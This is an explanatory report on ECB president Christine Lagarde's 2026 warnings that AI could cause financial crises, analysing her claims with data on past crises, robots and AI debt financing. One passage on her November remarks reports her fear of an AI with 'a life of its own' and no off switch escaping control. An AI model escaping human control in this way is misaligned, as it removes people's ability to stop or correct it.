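# Christine Lagarde's June 2026 warning that AI could trigger financial crises

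## What Lagarde said in Venice

In a speech in Venice on 17 June 2026, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could set off a financial crisis. In such a crisis, banks or markets stop lending, paying or trading normally, and the wider economy suffers. The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and supervises their largest banks. Lagarde argued that Europe could not stop the technology but could prepare for it. She also called for worldwide governance of AI, similar to the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

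The event was the 19th symposium of COTEC Europe, a yearly meeting of innovation associations from Italy, Spain and Portugal, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), a news agency report from two days before. Its theme was work in the age of AI. The official programme, COTEC Europe's *Rethinking work in the age of AI* (2026), scheduled Lagarde for the twenty minutes before the closing speeches by King Felipe VI of Spain, President António José Seguro of Portugal and President Sergio Mattarella of Italy. The three heads of state listened to her from the front row, according to Casa Real (2026), the Spanish royal household.

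Felipe and Mattarella shared parts of Lagarde's case, but she added the argument about finance. Felipe said that change can be reined in but not stopped, in a text that Casa Real published. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Mattarella to the EU* reported Mattarella's objection that "a very small number of private entities" controlled the technology.

The ECB does not appear to have published the speech, so this account relies on press reports. The fullest in English is The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore ran three short items, *EU*, *Markets* and *ECB*. Their English versions are machine translations, and one calls Lagarde "he". 信報財經新聞's *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險* is a Chinese account from the Hong Kong Economic Journal. It is unclear which language Lagarde spoke, so any of the English quotations may be a translation. In a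 few places, the differences between outlets change the meaning.

### The argument

The press reports do not preserve the order of the speech, but Lagarde's points form one argument, which starts with dependence. She said Europe relies heavily on AI systems from "a handful of companies". Il Sole 24 Ore reports that she placed those companies in a single jurisdiction, and specifically in "a single country within that jurisdiction", which makes little sense. Italian uses *stato* for both a country and an American state, so she may well have meant California. In the newspaper's translation, she cited as evidence that access to the most advanced models had stopped for 90 minutes the previous weekend. She said this kind of dependence was growing every day.

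"We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations," The Next Web quotes Lagarde as saying. In a longer quotation in the Miami Herald's *Europe fires another salvo at U.S. tech companies*, she adds that Europe can prepare, so that its citizens "can benefit from it and be protected from its dangers". The Herald took this as a defence of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, at a time when President Trump had brought technology executives to a G7 meeting. That reading seems strained, because in the quoted words she does not mention the Act and concedes that regulation cannot stop AI.

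Lagarde then said, in the sentence that made the headlines, that financial crises have "destroyed more jobs and wiped out more savings than technology ever has". The audience had spent the morning on AI and employment, and she now turned from the risks to jobs to the risks in banks and markets, which are the ECB's responsibility. Il Sole 24 Ore quoted her as saying that the ECB "can best serve the people of Europe" by making sure that AI does not turn into a financial crisis.

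The same Italian item has "wealth" where The Next Web has "savings". The Hong Kong Economic Journal also has "savings", though it and The Next Web may have worked from the same wire copy. The difference matters for checking the claim, because a fall in house prices can destroy a great deal of wealth without reducing anyone's savings.

Lagarde's claim is also narrower than The Next Web's summary of it as a warning that AI could trigger crises "worse than job losses". The quoted sentence compares past crises with past technologies. It would show that a crisis caused by AI would eliminate more jobs than AI itself only if AI affected employment roughly as earlier technologies did. Mattarella, speaking shortly afterwards from the same stage, denied that it does. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he argued that AI differs from every previous technological revolution because it reaches "highly cognitive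 functions" such as analysis, design and support for decisions.

Lagarde's most detailed account of how AI could cause a crisis concerned the stock market. She said technology investment in the United States had passed the level of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that collapsed in 2000. Seven companies made up almost a third of the American market, and their debts had grown too. When share prices and private debt rise strongly together, she said, a financial crisis follows within two years one time in seven. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that if the AI boom collapsed, the consequences "would not stop at the shores of the Atlantic", and that Europeans would face more expensive loans, lower confidence and, eventually, lost jobs and savings.

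Her other answer concerned the financial sector itself, where she expected AI to create "new concentrations of risk" and new openings for people who want to do harm. A concentration of risk arises when many banks depend on the same thing, such as one supplier of AI, so a single failure hits them all. The openings are for cyberattacks. A week earlier, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, had similarly warned that AI of the class of Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, "can be used to destroy the financial system".

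The reports of the Venice speech do not explain how either problem would grow into a crisis. Lagarde partly explained this on 1 October in another speech, published by the ECB as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). According to a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, she grouped the risks under financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics. In markets, she worried that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction, could magnify a shock and distort prices.

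### What Lagarde asked for

Lagarde wanted three things done, the smallest of which was for banks to spend more on resilience. She said the ECB had already tested 109 banks against a cyberattack scenario, and that they had fixed most of the weaknesses it exposed. Their chief executives would now be told by letter that preparing for AI attacks requires substantial spending. The Next Web calls the scenario "AI-powered" and attributes the letters to Lagarde. The Hong Kong Economic Journal describes the scenario as a "major" cyberattack, with no mention of AI, and attributes the letters to unnamed officials. The discrepancy about the scenario matters more, because a bank that can cope with a conventional attack may not be able to cope with an AI-assisted one.

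She also called for a European capital markets union, a long-standing plan to let money move between investors and companies across EU borders as easily as inside one country, so that firms can raise funds by selling shares and bonds instead of relying on their national banks. The link with AI is not obvious from the Venice reports, but Lagarde explained it over the following months. In Geneva in August, she said Europe had largely missed the gains of the first digital revolution and must not repeat that with AI, according to Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026). In Vienna in September, she argued that capital markets develop to finance projects too big for banks, as American markets did with the railways in the 1860s and 1870s, and that AI could be such a project for Europe, according to *Bce*, a report by the Italian news agency Il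 Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

So the union is meant to reduce Europe's dependence by funding European AI. That is harder to reconcile with the warning about share prices, since the more European savings go into AI companies, the more Europeans lose if the boom ends. The railway example supports the case for investment, but it is also a warning. In 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had invested too heavily in railway bonds, set off one of the worst financial panics of the century. In Venice, however, Lagarde paired the union with a call for careful oversight.

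Lagarde's largest request was for global governance of AI, but this is the least documented part of the speech, and no outlet quotes her words on it. The Next Web reports that she asked for governance "modelled on" the non-proliferation agreements, which are meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The Hong Kong Economic Journal has the weaker "some form of" global governance, similar to the agreements that kept the world safe at the height of the Cold War. The Next Web adds that the nuclear treaties worked because they gave adversaries a shared framework, but that explanation is the outlet's own. The reports do not make clear whether Lagarde was thinking of inspections, of limits on who may hold the technology, or only of the fact that rivals managed to agree.

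In April, after Anthropic had disclosed what Mythos could do, Lagarde told Bloomberg TV that she did not think a governance framework for such things existed and that "we need to work on that". The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported the interview alongside Anthropic's warning that such capabilities would soon "proliferate", so the language of arms control was already in use before she spoke in Venice.

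On 5 November she said she hoped the United States and China would join an international framework, and that it would exist before an incident made one unavoidable. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce* reported her fear of an AI with "a life of its own" and no off switch, which she illustrated with an air traffic control system that slips out of control after a malicious intervention. She granted that regulation hinders innovation and competitiveness. By then she was emphasizing the participation of the two leading powers and human control of AI, neither of which is specifically a financial concern.

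### What was happening and what could happen

Lagarde's claims about the present mostly concerned conditions in which a crisis might start: the dependence on a few companies, the scale of American investment, and the weight of seven firms in one market. She said that growth in private debt was contained and that "we are not seeing the emergence of such a crisis", but that the trend called for attention.

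Because of that qualification, which only Il Sole 24 Ore reported, the one-in-seven figure is not a forecast for the AI boom. The figure describes what has tended to happen when share prices and private debt surge together, whatever the cause. By Lagarde's account, private debt was not surging in June 2026, even though the big technology companies were borrowing more. No report mentions her giving an overall probability that AI will cause a financial crisis.

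The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the speech, *ECB President Warns of AI-Induced Financial Stability Risks*, classifies it as a "hazard", the label for plausible future harm, and notes that no actual harm had occurred. An AI wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view, but the classification seems right.

### Lagarde's powers

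The ECB sets monetary policy and supervises banks, and it keeps the two jobs separate. Monetary policy aims at stable prices and works mainly through interest rates. At its June 2026 meeting, the ECB raised its key rates by a quarter of a percentage point, according to TMGM's *Lagarde speech*, a summary on a broker's website. As a supervisor, the ECB checks individual banks and can order them to correct weaknesses. The cyberattack test and the letters to chief executives are part of this work. Supervision has its own Supervisory Board, whose members also give speeches on subjects like this one, as Tuominen (2025) did in *Improving banks' resilience to hybrid threats*. The jobs are separate because they can conflict. A supervisor worried about a weak bank might welcome low interest rates when high ones are needed to control inflation.

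Lagarde also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor the financial system as a whole. The board works on macroprudential policy, which aims to protect the system rather than single firms. In *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy*, Lagarde (2024) told the ESRB's annual conference that such policy had traditionally focused on banks, particularly on real estate booms and busts. The board can issue only non-binding warnings and recommendations. Much of its work is advocacy. For example, ESRB (2025) pressed for gaps in the rules on crypto-assets to be closed.

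Neither of Lagarde's posts gives her authority over AI companies or American share prices. She can act directly on only one of her three requests, the resilience of banks. A capital markets union requires EU legislation, and global governance needs governments to act, including several outside Europe.

### How a shock becomes a crisis

Share prices often fall and computers often fail without causing a financial crisis. Whether a shock spreads depends largely on borrowing. Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by the investor's own money, or equity. A fund that buys €100 million of shares with €10 million of its own and €90 million of loans has a leverage of 10, and a 10% fall in the shares wipes out its equity. More generally, a fall of 1/*L* wipes out the equity of a fund with a leverage of *L*.

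The fund gets into trouble well before that point. Suppose the shares lose 1%. The fund now has €99 million in assets, €90 million in debt and €9 million in equity, so its leverage has risen to 11. If its lenders insist on 10, it must sell €9 million of shares and use the money to repay debt. A 1% fall has forced it to sell about 9% of its holdings. When many funds do this at once, the result is a fire sale, in which forced selling pushes prices down and forces others to sell.

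Liquidity is the ability to pay what is due now, or to sell an asset quickly without a large loss. A bank that has lent its depositors' money as thirty-year mortgages may own more than it owes and still run out of cash if half the depositors withdraw their money on the same day. Fire sales make this worse because the bank can no longer sell its assets at a decent price.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the whole system stops working properly. For example, if the leveraged funds cannot repay their loans, the banks that lent to them take losses. Other banks don't know which banks are in trouble, so they stop lending to any of them, and at that stage it is a financial crisis. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks in the United States and Europe became afraid to lend to one another, and companies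 that had never dealt with Lehman could not borrow and began to cut jobs.

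## Do financial crises destroy more jobs and savings than technology?

Lagarde's comparison, as quoted by The Next Web, is about "recent history". For that period it holds up fairly well on jobs if one counts net losses, meaning the jobs that disappear minus the new ones that appear. Over a longer period, technology has destroyed far more jobs than financial crises have, if one counts only the jobs that disappeared. Her claim about savings is almost true by definition, because people keep most of their savings in banks and markets.

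### How a crisis costs jobs and savings

A financial crisis reaches most workers through bank lending. Suppose a bank has €100 billion in assets, mostly loans, and €5 billion in equity, so its leverage is 20. Borrowers then default on €1 billion, leaving the bank with €99 billion in assets and €4 billion in equity. It must cut its assets to €80 billion to bring its leverage back to 20, either by selling some or by refusing to renew loans when they fall due. A loss of €1 billion can therefore remove up to €19 billion of credit. The bank could raise new equity instead, but few investors want to buy bank shares during a crisis, so governments often provide the money.

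Companies that cannot renew their loans cancel investments and then cut staff. Builders and machinery makers lose orders. People who have lost their jobs or fear losing them spend less, so shops and restaurants lay off workers too. Some of the unemployed stop paying their mortgages, which adds to the losses at the banks.

Meanwhile the prices of shares and houses fall, partly because of fire sales, so savers who need to sell get less. Public debt grows because tax revenue falls along with incomes and profits and governments spend more on benefits. A government that later cuts its budget to control the debt may lay off public employees years after the banks have recovered.

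### Output and unemployment after past crises

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. The IMF published the paper, but Laeven is the ECB's head of research. To qualify, a crisis must normally involve both serious distress in a country's banking system, such as runs or heavy losses, and a large response by the authorities. They must take at least three of six measures, which include nationalizing banks, guaranteeing their debts and freezing deposits. The failures of three American regional banks and Credit Suisse in 2023 did not qualify.

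To estimate what a crisis cost, Laeven and Valencia extend the country's earlier trend in GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year. They then add up the shortfalls from that trend over four years, starting with the year the crisis began. If output falls short by 5%, 10%, 9% and 8%, the loss is 32% of one year's output. The median loss was 31.75% in high-income countries and 10.8% in other countries. The crisis that began in the United States in 2007 cost 30%, while Germany's cost 12.3% and Ireland's 107.7%.

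Laeven and Valencia warn that the banking crisis did not cause all of these losses. Most of the 13 episodes they have added since 2020 began outside the financial sector, several of them with the fall in oil prices from late 2014, which hit producers such as Angola and Azerbaijan. Lower oil prices would have led to job losses there even if the banks had been sound. Also, if a boom pushed up output before the crisis, extending the trend overstates what the country could have gone on producing.

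Output is also only a rough guide to employment. *The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) looks directly at unemployment in 14 severe crises, from the United States in 1929 to Argentina in 2001. The unemployment rate rose by an average of 7 percentage points over almost five years. Without the Great Depression, when it rose by more than 20 points, the average would be about 6. Reinhart and Rogoff deliberately chose severe crises and measured from the lowest point of unemployment to the highest, so their average describes bad crises at their worst.

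*After the Fall* (Reinhart, 2010) compared the ten years after severe financial crises with the ten years before, which makes its results less sensitive to peak unemployment. In five advanced economies, the median unemployment rate was about 5 percentage points higher in the decade after the crisis, which means that much of the damage lasted.

As for savings, Reinhart and Rogoff found that in financial crises, house prices fell by an average of 35% after inflation over about six years, and share prices fell by 56% over about three and a half. Government debt rose by 86% in real terms within three years, mainly because tax revenue fell and governments spent money to fight the recession. Bank rescues were often only a minor cause.

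Falling house prices don't necessarily reduce anyone's savings, but a pensioner who has to sell shares at the bottom of the market does lose some. People lose bank deposits less often. Argentina froze deposits for a year from December 2001, according to Laeven and Valencia, and Cyprus and Greece restricted withdrawals in 2013 and 2015. The worst recent case is Lebanon, where a crisis began in 2019. The IMF put losses in Lebanon's financial system at about $70 billion, more than three times the country's GDP in 2022. Rich countries are more likely to guarantee what their banks owe, so savings are much less likely to be "wiped out" in Germany than in Lebanon.

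### The euro area from 2008 to 2013

Lagarde's audience would remember the European crisis best. Anderton, Jarvis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparisons and contrasts of the impact of the crisis*, a study by central bank economists, estimated that it destroyed more than 5.5 million jobs. Unemployment in the euro area rose from 7.3% in early 2008 to 12.0% in mid-2013. About 4 million jobs disappeared during and after the recession of 2008–09, when credit and world trade shrank. Another 1.8 million disappeared in a second recession, from late 2011 to early 2013, after investors began to doubt that some governments could repay their debts. The governments under most pressure also cut their own staff during the second recession.

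In November 2013, 19.2 million people in the euro area were unemployed, according to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment rate at 12.1%* (2014). The unemployment rate among people under 25 in the labour force was 24.2% in the euro area as a whole and 57.7% in Spain.

Job losses varied widely between countries. By mid-2014 the unemployment rate had risen by 18 percentage points in Greece and 15 in Spain, while Germany's was lower than before the crisis. Yet German output fell more than Spanish output in the first recession, by 6.8% compared with 5.0%. German firms reduced working hours with the help of public subsidies. In Spain, temporary contracts had made up about a third of all employment contracts at their peak, which made it easy to let people go. Spain also had an overheated construction industry, and many of its building jobs would probably not have lasted anyway. The number of jobs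 a crisis destroys therefore depends a great deal on labour law, government policy and the boom that came before.

### The effect of industrial robots

Industrial robots are a useful comparison because they are built to do work that people did before, and economists have studied them closely. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated their effect in the United States. They measured each area's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries with the advances in robotics in each industry. An area full of car factories counted as highly exposed, regardless of how many robots its own firms bought. They used this measure because a local slump could both reduce employment and change how many robots firms buy. They also checked that employment in the most exposed areas had not already been following a different trend before 1990.

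*A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, an article by Brown from MIT's business school, reports results for 722 local labour markets. Between 1990 and 2007, American firms added about one robot per thousand workers. In the average area, this lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points compared with an area with no exposure, or about six jobs lost per robot. The national effect was smaller, at 0.2 points or 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots also make goods cheaper and raise some incomes elsewhere. Wages fell by 0.42%.

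Brown gives the total as about 400,000 jobs, which would correspond to roughly 120,000 robots. This national figure is less certain than the local ones because Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use an economic model to estimate the benefit that all areas share, which a comparison between areas cannot detect.

Robots seem to have caused no net job loss in Germany, even though they are much more common there than in the United States, as the German researchers noted in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Suedekum and Woessner, 2018) found that robots had no effect on total local employment between 1994 and 2014. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues) estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that new service jobs fully offset the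 manufacturing losses. Existing employees kept more stable jobs, and the burden fell mostly on young people just starting work.

### Comparing the two

The table compares the euro area crisis with robots in the United States. Using the American estimate instead of the German one makes this a harder test of Lagarde's claim.

| Case | Jobs lost | Period | Gross or net | What was measured | Source |
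|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area crisis | More than 5.5 million | Early 2008 to mid-2013 | Probably net | Fall in employment from its level before the crisis | Anderton and colleagues |
| Industrial robots in the United States | About 400,000 | 1990 to 2007 | Net | Estimated difference from an economy without the added robots | Brown |

The two labour forces were similar in size, but the crisis destroyed about 14 times as many jobs as the robots did, and more than 40 times as many per year.

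Anderton and colleagues describe the 5.5 million as people who lost their jobs, but the number is close to the 4% fall in total employment, so it is probably a net figure. A larger problem is that the two estimates use different baselines. The crisis figure is a before-and-after count that starts from a record low in unemployment at the end of a boom. The robot figure compares actual employment with an estimate of what it would have been without the robots, so the United States could have gained millions of jobs in those years and still had 400,000 fewer than it otherwise would have.

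Most jobs lost in a crisis eventually return in some form, whereas a robot may replace a worker for good. If each of the 5.5 million jobs was missing for four years on average, the total loss was 22 million years of work, which 400,000 permanent job losses would take 55 years to match. Sudden losses are also harder on workers, because they must compete for jobs with everyone else who has just been laid off. By the end of 2013, the long-term unemployed made up more than 6% of the euro area's labour force, over twice the share before the crisis. When change is gradual, firms can shrink their workforce by not replacing people who retire, although young people then find it harder to get a first job.

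Robots are only one fairly specialized technology, and nobody has a reliable total for the effect of computers, software and the internet on jobs. Their combined net effect would have to be 14 times that of robots to match one European crisis. Losses on that scale seem unlikely, because unemployment in the euro area fell to its record low after a decade in which most offices and homes went online.

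Technology has eliminated far more jobs than any financial crisis if we count gross losses, meaning every job that ceased to exist, regardless of how many new ones were created. Around 1900, about two in five American workers worked in farming, and today fewer than one in fifty do. Machines, fertilizers and better seeds eliminated most of those jobs, while other industries created many more over the same century. On this measure, Lagarde's claim depends on the words "in recent history".

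Technology seldom destroys savings directly. It can make a company's shares worthless by making its products obsolete, lower house prices in a town that loses its factory, or reduce wages so that people have less to save. But when many people lose savings at once, banks or markets are nearly always involved. Even when the dot-com boom ended, investors lost money because they had paid too much for internet shares, while the internet kept growing. One could blame either technology or finance for those losses, but Lagarde's comparison requires assigning them to one or the other.

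### Whether AI will follow the pattern

Three months before the Venice speech, the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane (2026), reported in *AI and the euro area economy* little sign that AI had substantially affected employment in the euro area. In the ECB's survey of about 5,000 firms, using AI had so far made no difference to employment, and firms that used it intensively had added staff, mainly those that used it for research and development. But only 7% of firms made significant use of AI. Lane also cited an analysis of EU firms in which AI raised productivity by 4% without reducing employment.

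Studies of individual firms can miss job losses at other firms. Acemoglu and other economists found that French manufacturers that bought robots became more productive and profitable, but employment in their industries fell, according to Brown. Firms that adopt AI may likewise take business from competitors, which then lay people off.

American research avoids this problem by following occupations instead of firms. Lane cited a 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory, who found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. They did find hints that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations, which resembles what happened with robots in Germany. Very large European companies gave the ECB a gloomier picture than its survey did, naming AI as one of the main reasons for their weak hiring plans even though they expected business to improve.

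These findings may soon be out of date. Lane's survey data end in late 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. The share of euro area employees who use AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, a level that personal computers and the internet took about a decade to reach. The faster AI spreads, the more any job losses would resemble the sudden losses in a financial crisis.

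More fundamentally, the past may be a poor guide because earlier automation left other work for people to do. A robot that welds car bodies cannot do the work of a nurse or an accountant, so the German economy could replace factory jobs with service jobs. If AI can do most kinds of work, including the new kinds that economic growth creates, displaced workers may not find other jobs. Unemployment might then stay high, whereas after a financial crisis it eventually falls.

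Lagarde has taken this possibility seriously. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) told a conference in Frankfurt that 23% to 29% of European workers were highly exposed to AI. She thought this need not mean a "job apocalypse", because it was reasonable to expect AI to displace some jobs and create others, as earlier technologies had. But she asked whether the change would be faster this time. She also said that Europe should act as if AI will probably become what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called "a country of geniuses in a data centre". AI that capable would be unlikely to follow the historical pattern, because it could compete for most office work.

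The euro area crisis reduced employment by about 4%, so AI could destroy more jobs than the crisis did without replacing most workers. Lagarde cited a 2023 International Labour Organization estimate that about 5% of jobs in advanced economies were highly suited to automation. On that estimate, AI would have to eliminate four-fifths of those jobs, with no new ones to replace them, to match the crisis. Lane cited a 2024 IMF study that found about 60% of jobs in advanced economies exposed to AI, with roughly half of those at risk of displacement. If that is right, a net loss of one in seven or eight of the jobs at risk would match the crisis.

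Even with these caveats, Lagarde's claim holds for recent history. But it is not a forecast, and it cannot show that AI will do the most harm in finance.

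## How a fall in AI investment could become a crisis

The route to a crisis that Lagarde described most fully in Venice starts with investors expecting large profits from AI and companies borrowing to build the data centres needed to earn them. If the profits fall short, shareholders would lose money, but a financial crisis would follow only if the losses also reached lenders and funds that could not absorb them.

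### From high expectations to lost jobs

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on the profits investors expect. Someone who pays 40 times a company's yearly profit for its shares is paying mostly for future profits. High share prices also encourage investment. When a company's shares jump after it announces a data centre, it has good reason to announce another, and its rivals feel they must keep up. Hernández de Cos (2026), head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that this race could make AI investment excessive. Presenting the BIS's annual economic report in *Strengthening foundations for the future*, he compared the boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, the 1920s and the dot-com years.

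At first the big technology companies paid for data centres mostly out of their own earnings, but their planned spending has outgrown those earnings. In January, the BIS paper *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that companies would turn to debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). By October, another BIS paper, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), described a rising share of long-term debt and of complex arrangements that keep debt off companies' balance sheets.

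Suppose a developer builds a data centre for €10 billion, using €2 billion of its own money and a ten-year loan of €8 billion from a private credit fund. A large cloud company rents the centre for five years. Chips make up much of the cost, and they may be out of date before the loan falls due. If AI services earn less than expected, the tenant leaves when the lease ends. By then the developer has repaid €2 billion and owes €6 billion, but the centre is worth only €4 billion. The developer loses everything it put in, and the fund loses €2 billion.

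Tobias Adrian, who heads the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, pointed to a mismatch between AI infrastructure and the loans that finance it at an ECB conference in Sintra on 30 June. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) said that the largest technology firms finance about half of their AI infrastructure in credit markets, and that their chips and buildings may lose their value before the loans fall due. He thought the mismatch manageable as long as profits stay strong.

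AI profits could disappoint even if the technology succeeds. Adrian's main worries were that free open-source models would make it hard to charge for AI, and that the leading developers would compete away each other's profits. The ECB also mentioned cheaper models as a threat to earnings, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). An advance in AI could therefore set off a fall in investment. A model that did the same work with a tenth of the chips would benefit its users but hurt anyone who had lent money against the chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, though no crisis followed.

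A larger and more lasting fall would hurt the economy even if every lender stayed sound. Companies would cancel data centres, and the firms that supply chips, cables and cooling would lose orders. Hernández de Cos credited AI investment with lifting American growth and Asian exports over the previous year, so its end would remove that support. He also expected a crash to reduce consumer spending more than past crashes did, because households now own more shares. A common rule of thumb is that people cut their yearly spending by about three cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If American households lost $20 trillion on shares, they would spend $600 billion less a year, or about 2% of American GDP. That could cause a recession in the United States and job losses at European exporters.

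The damage is worse if lenders take losses. Investors in the private credit fund see the €2 billion loss and ask for their money back. Since nobody wants to buy its data centre loans, the fund sells its better assets, which also lowers the prices of assets unrelated to AI. Banks that have lent to such funds demand more security or refuse to renew their loans. Lenders become cautious and charge everyone more, including a European manufacturer whose loan falls due that month. Companies then cut jobs, as in any other credit squeeze.

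### The crashes of 2000 and 2008

The dot-com crash destroyed far more wealth than the American mortgage losses that began the 2008 crisis. The Nasdaq index, which contains most of the big American technology shares, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and its companies lost roughly $5 trillion in value. In 2007, official estimates of the losses on risky American mortgages were a few hundred billion dollars at most. Yet American unemployment peaked at 6.3% after the dot-com crash and at 10% after the 2008 crisis.

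The main difference between the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis was who held the losses and how much they had borrowed. Pension funds and households owned most of the internet shares and had usually bought them with their own money. They became poorer, but nobody could force them to sell. In 2008, banks and other highly leveraged firms held much of the mortgage debt. Lehman Brothers' assets were about 30 times its equity, so a fall of little more than 3% in their value would wipe out that equity. Many of these firms also depended on loans that they had to renew every few days.

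Telephone companies also borrowed heavily and recklessly in the dot-com years, to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Several went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. Their lenders lost a lot of money, but most had enough equity to survive. This may be the closest parallel to the data centres, and it shows that a debt-financed building boom can fail without bringing down the banks. It is only partly reassuring, because an AI chip from 2026 may be worth very little by 2032, whereas a fibre-optic cable from 1999 could still carry traffic in 2010.

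### One time in seven

Lagarde said there is a one-in-seven chance of a crisis within two years when share prices and private debt surge together. None of the press reports from Venice cites a study for that figure. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), the most prominent research on the question, puts the chance considerably higher.

Greenwood and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and defined a danger zone, which they call the "R-zone". A country is in the business version of the zone if two things have happened over the past three years:

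- The debt of non-financial companies has grown, relative to GDP, by more than in four-fifths of all the country-years in the sample. In practice this means an increase of about 9 percentage points of GDP.
- Share prices have risen by more than in two-thirds of the country-years, which means about 30% after inflation.

The household version uses household debt and house prices instead, with thresholds of 7.6 percentage points for debt and about 13.5% for prices. The United States was in that zone from 2002 to 2006. A crisis here means either a banking panic or a fall of more than 30% in bank shares together with widespread bank failures.

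The table compares the results with the ordinary chance of a crisis. Crises start in roughly 3 to 4% of country-years, depending on the historical list used. If *p* is the yearly chance, the chance of at least one crisis starting within two years is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 5.9% when *p* is 3% and 7.8% when *p* is 4%.

| Crisis begins within | Ordinary chance | Business danger zone | Household danger zone |
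|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3–4% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Two years | 6–8% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Three years | 9–12% | 45.3% | 36.8% |

Lagarde's figure of one in seven (14.3%) is about twice the ordinary two-year chance of a crisis. Greenwood and colleagues found a risk of more than one in four over the same period, and close to one in two over three years for the business zone.

Lagarde's number is very close to their figures for one year, so "within two years" may be a mistake made somewhere between a study and the newspaper. A looser definition of a strong rise would also explain it. Calculations from the detailed results that Greenwood and colleagues published show that a crisis began within two years in 14.2% of cases where business debt growth was in the top two-fifths and share price growth was above the lowest third. The same calculation for household debt and house prices gives 14.6%.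 The match may be a coincidence, and she may have used another study. Still, these results show that one in seven is a reasonable figure for a moderate boom and too low for an extreme one.

The same results give the best statistical evidence that debt matters more than share prices. When share prices had surged but business debt had grown at a middling rate, a crisis began within three years in 11.1% of cases, only slightly more often than usual. When debt had surged but share prices had done poorly, the figure was 19.3%. When both had surged, it was 45.3%.

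That last figure is based on about 75 country-years, many of which are consecutive years of a single boom, such as Sweden's from 1987 to 1989. Because there are fewer independent cases than that, the estimate could easily be off by ten points or more. Greenwood and colleagues checked that the pattern holds when they leave out the 2008 crisis, or when they set the thresholds using only what was known at the time. They count only banking crises, so a crash whose losses fell mainly on private credit funds might do a great deal of damage without being counted.

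Germany was far from the danger zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Greenwood and colleagues took this into account and put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and the crisis came in 2008. German banks had bought American mortgage securities, so they suffered from a boom elsewhere. This history fits Lagarde's remark that Europe would "not remain a bystander" if optimism about AI vanished.

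As Lagarde acknowledged, private debt was not surging in June 2026, but American shares had easily passed the price threshold. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, rose by more than half after inflation in the three years to the end of 2025. If debt growth was ordinary, the historical risk was much closer to the 11% over three years than to the 45%. Crises can still start without a surge in debt, and more than a third of those in the sample did not follow a danger zone of either kind.

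### The debts of the AI boom in late 2026

Whether debt growth is contained depends on what counts as debt. A cloud company that signs a ten-year lease on a data centre has committed to a decade of rent, but under American accounting rules the lease appears among its liabilities only once the centre is in use. In the meantime, the centre's owner can borrow against the promised rent.

Eight companies had together made more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments by mid-2026, according to an estimate in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November. They are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. The total was well above the companies' reported liabilities, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in the Fortune article *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The US Federal Reserve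 had just counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method. Its figure includes contracts that oblige a company to pay for a service even if it doesn't use it, and guarantees to cover the owner's loss if a building or chip turns out to be worth less than agreed.

These sums are large enough to matter for the danger zone. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so a 9-percentage-point rise in business debt would be about $2.7 trillion. Adding the full $4 trillion to the official debt figures would overstate the debt, because companies will pay it over many years, some of it predates the last three years, and nobody has yet borrowed against all of it. The official figures also already include some of the developers' borrowing. But if even half of these commitments represent new borrowing that the official figures miss, the United States could be much closer to the zone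 than those figures suggest.

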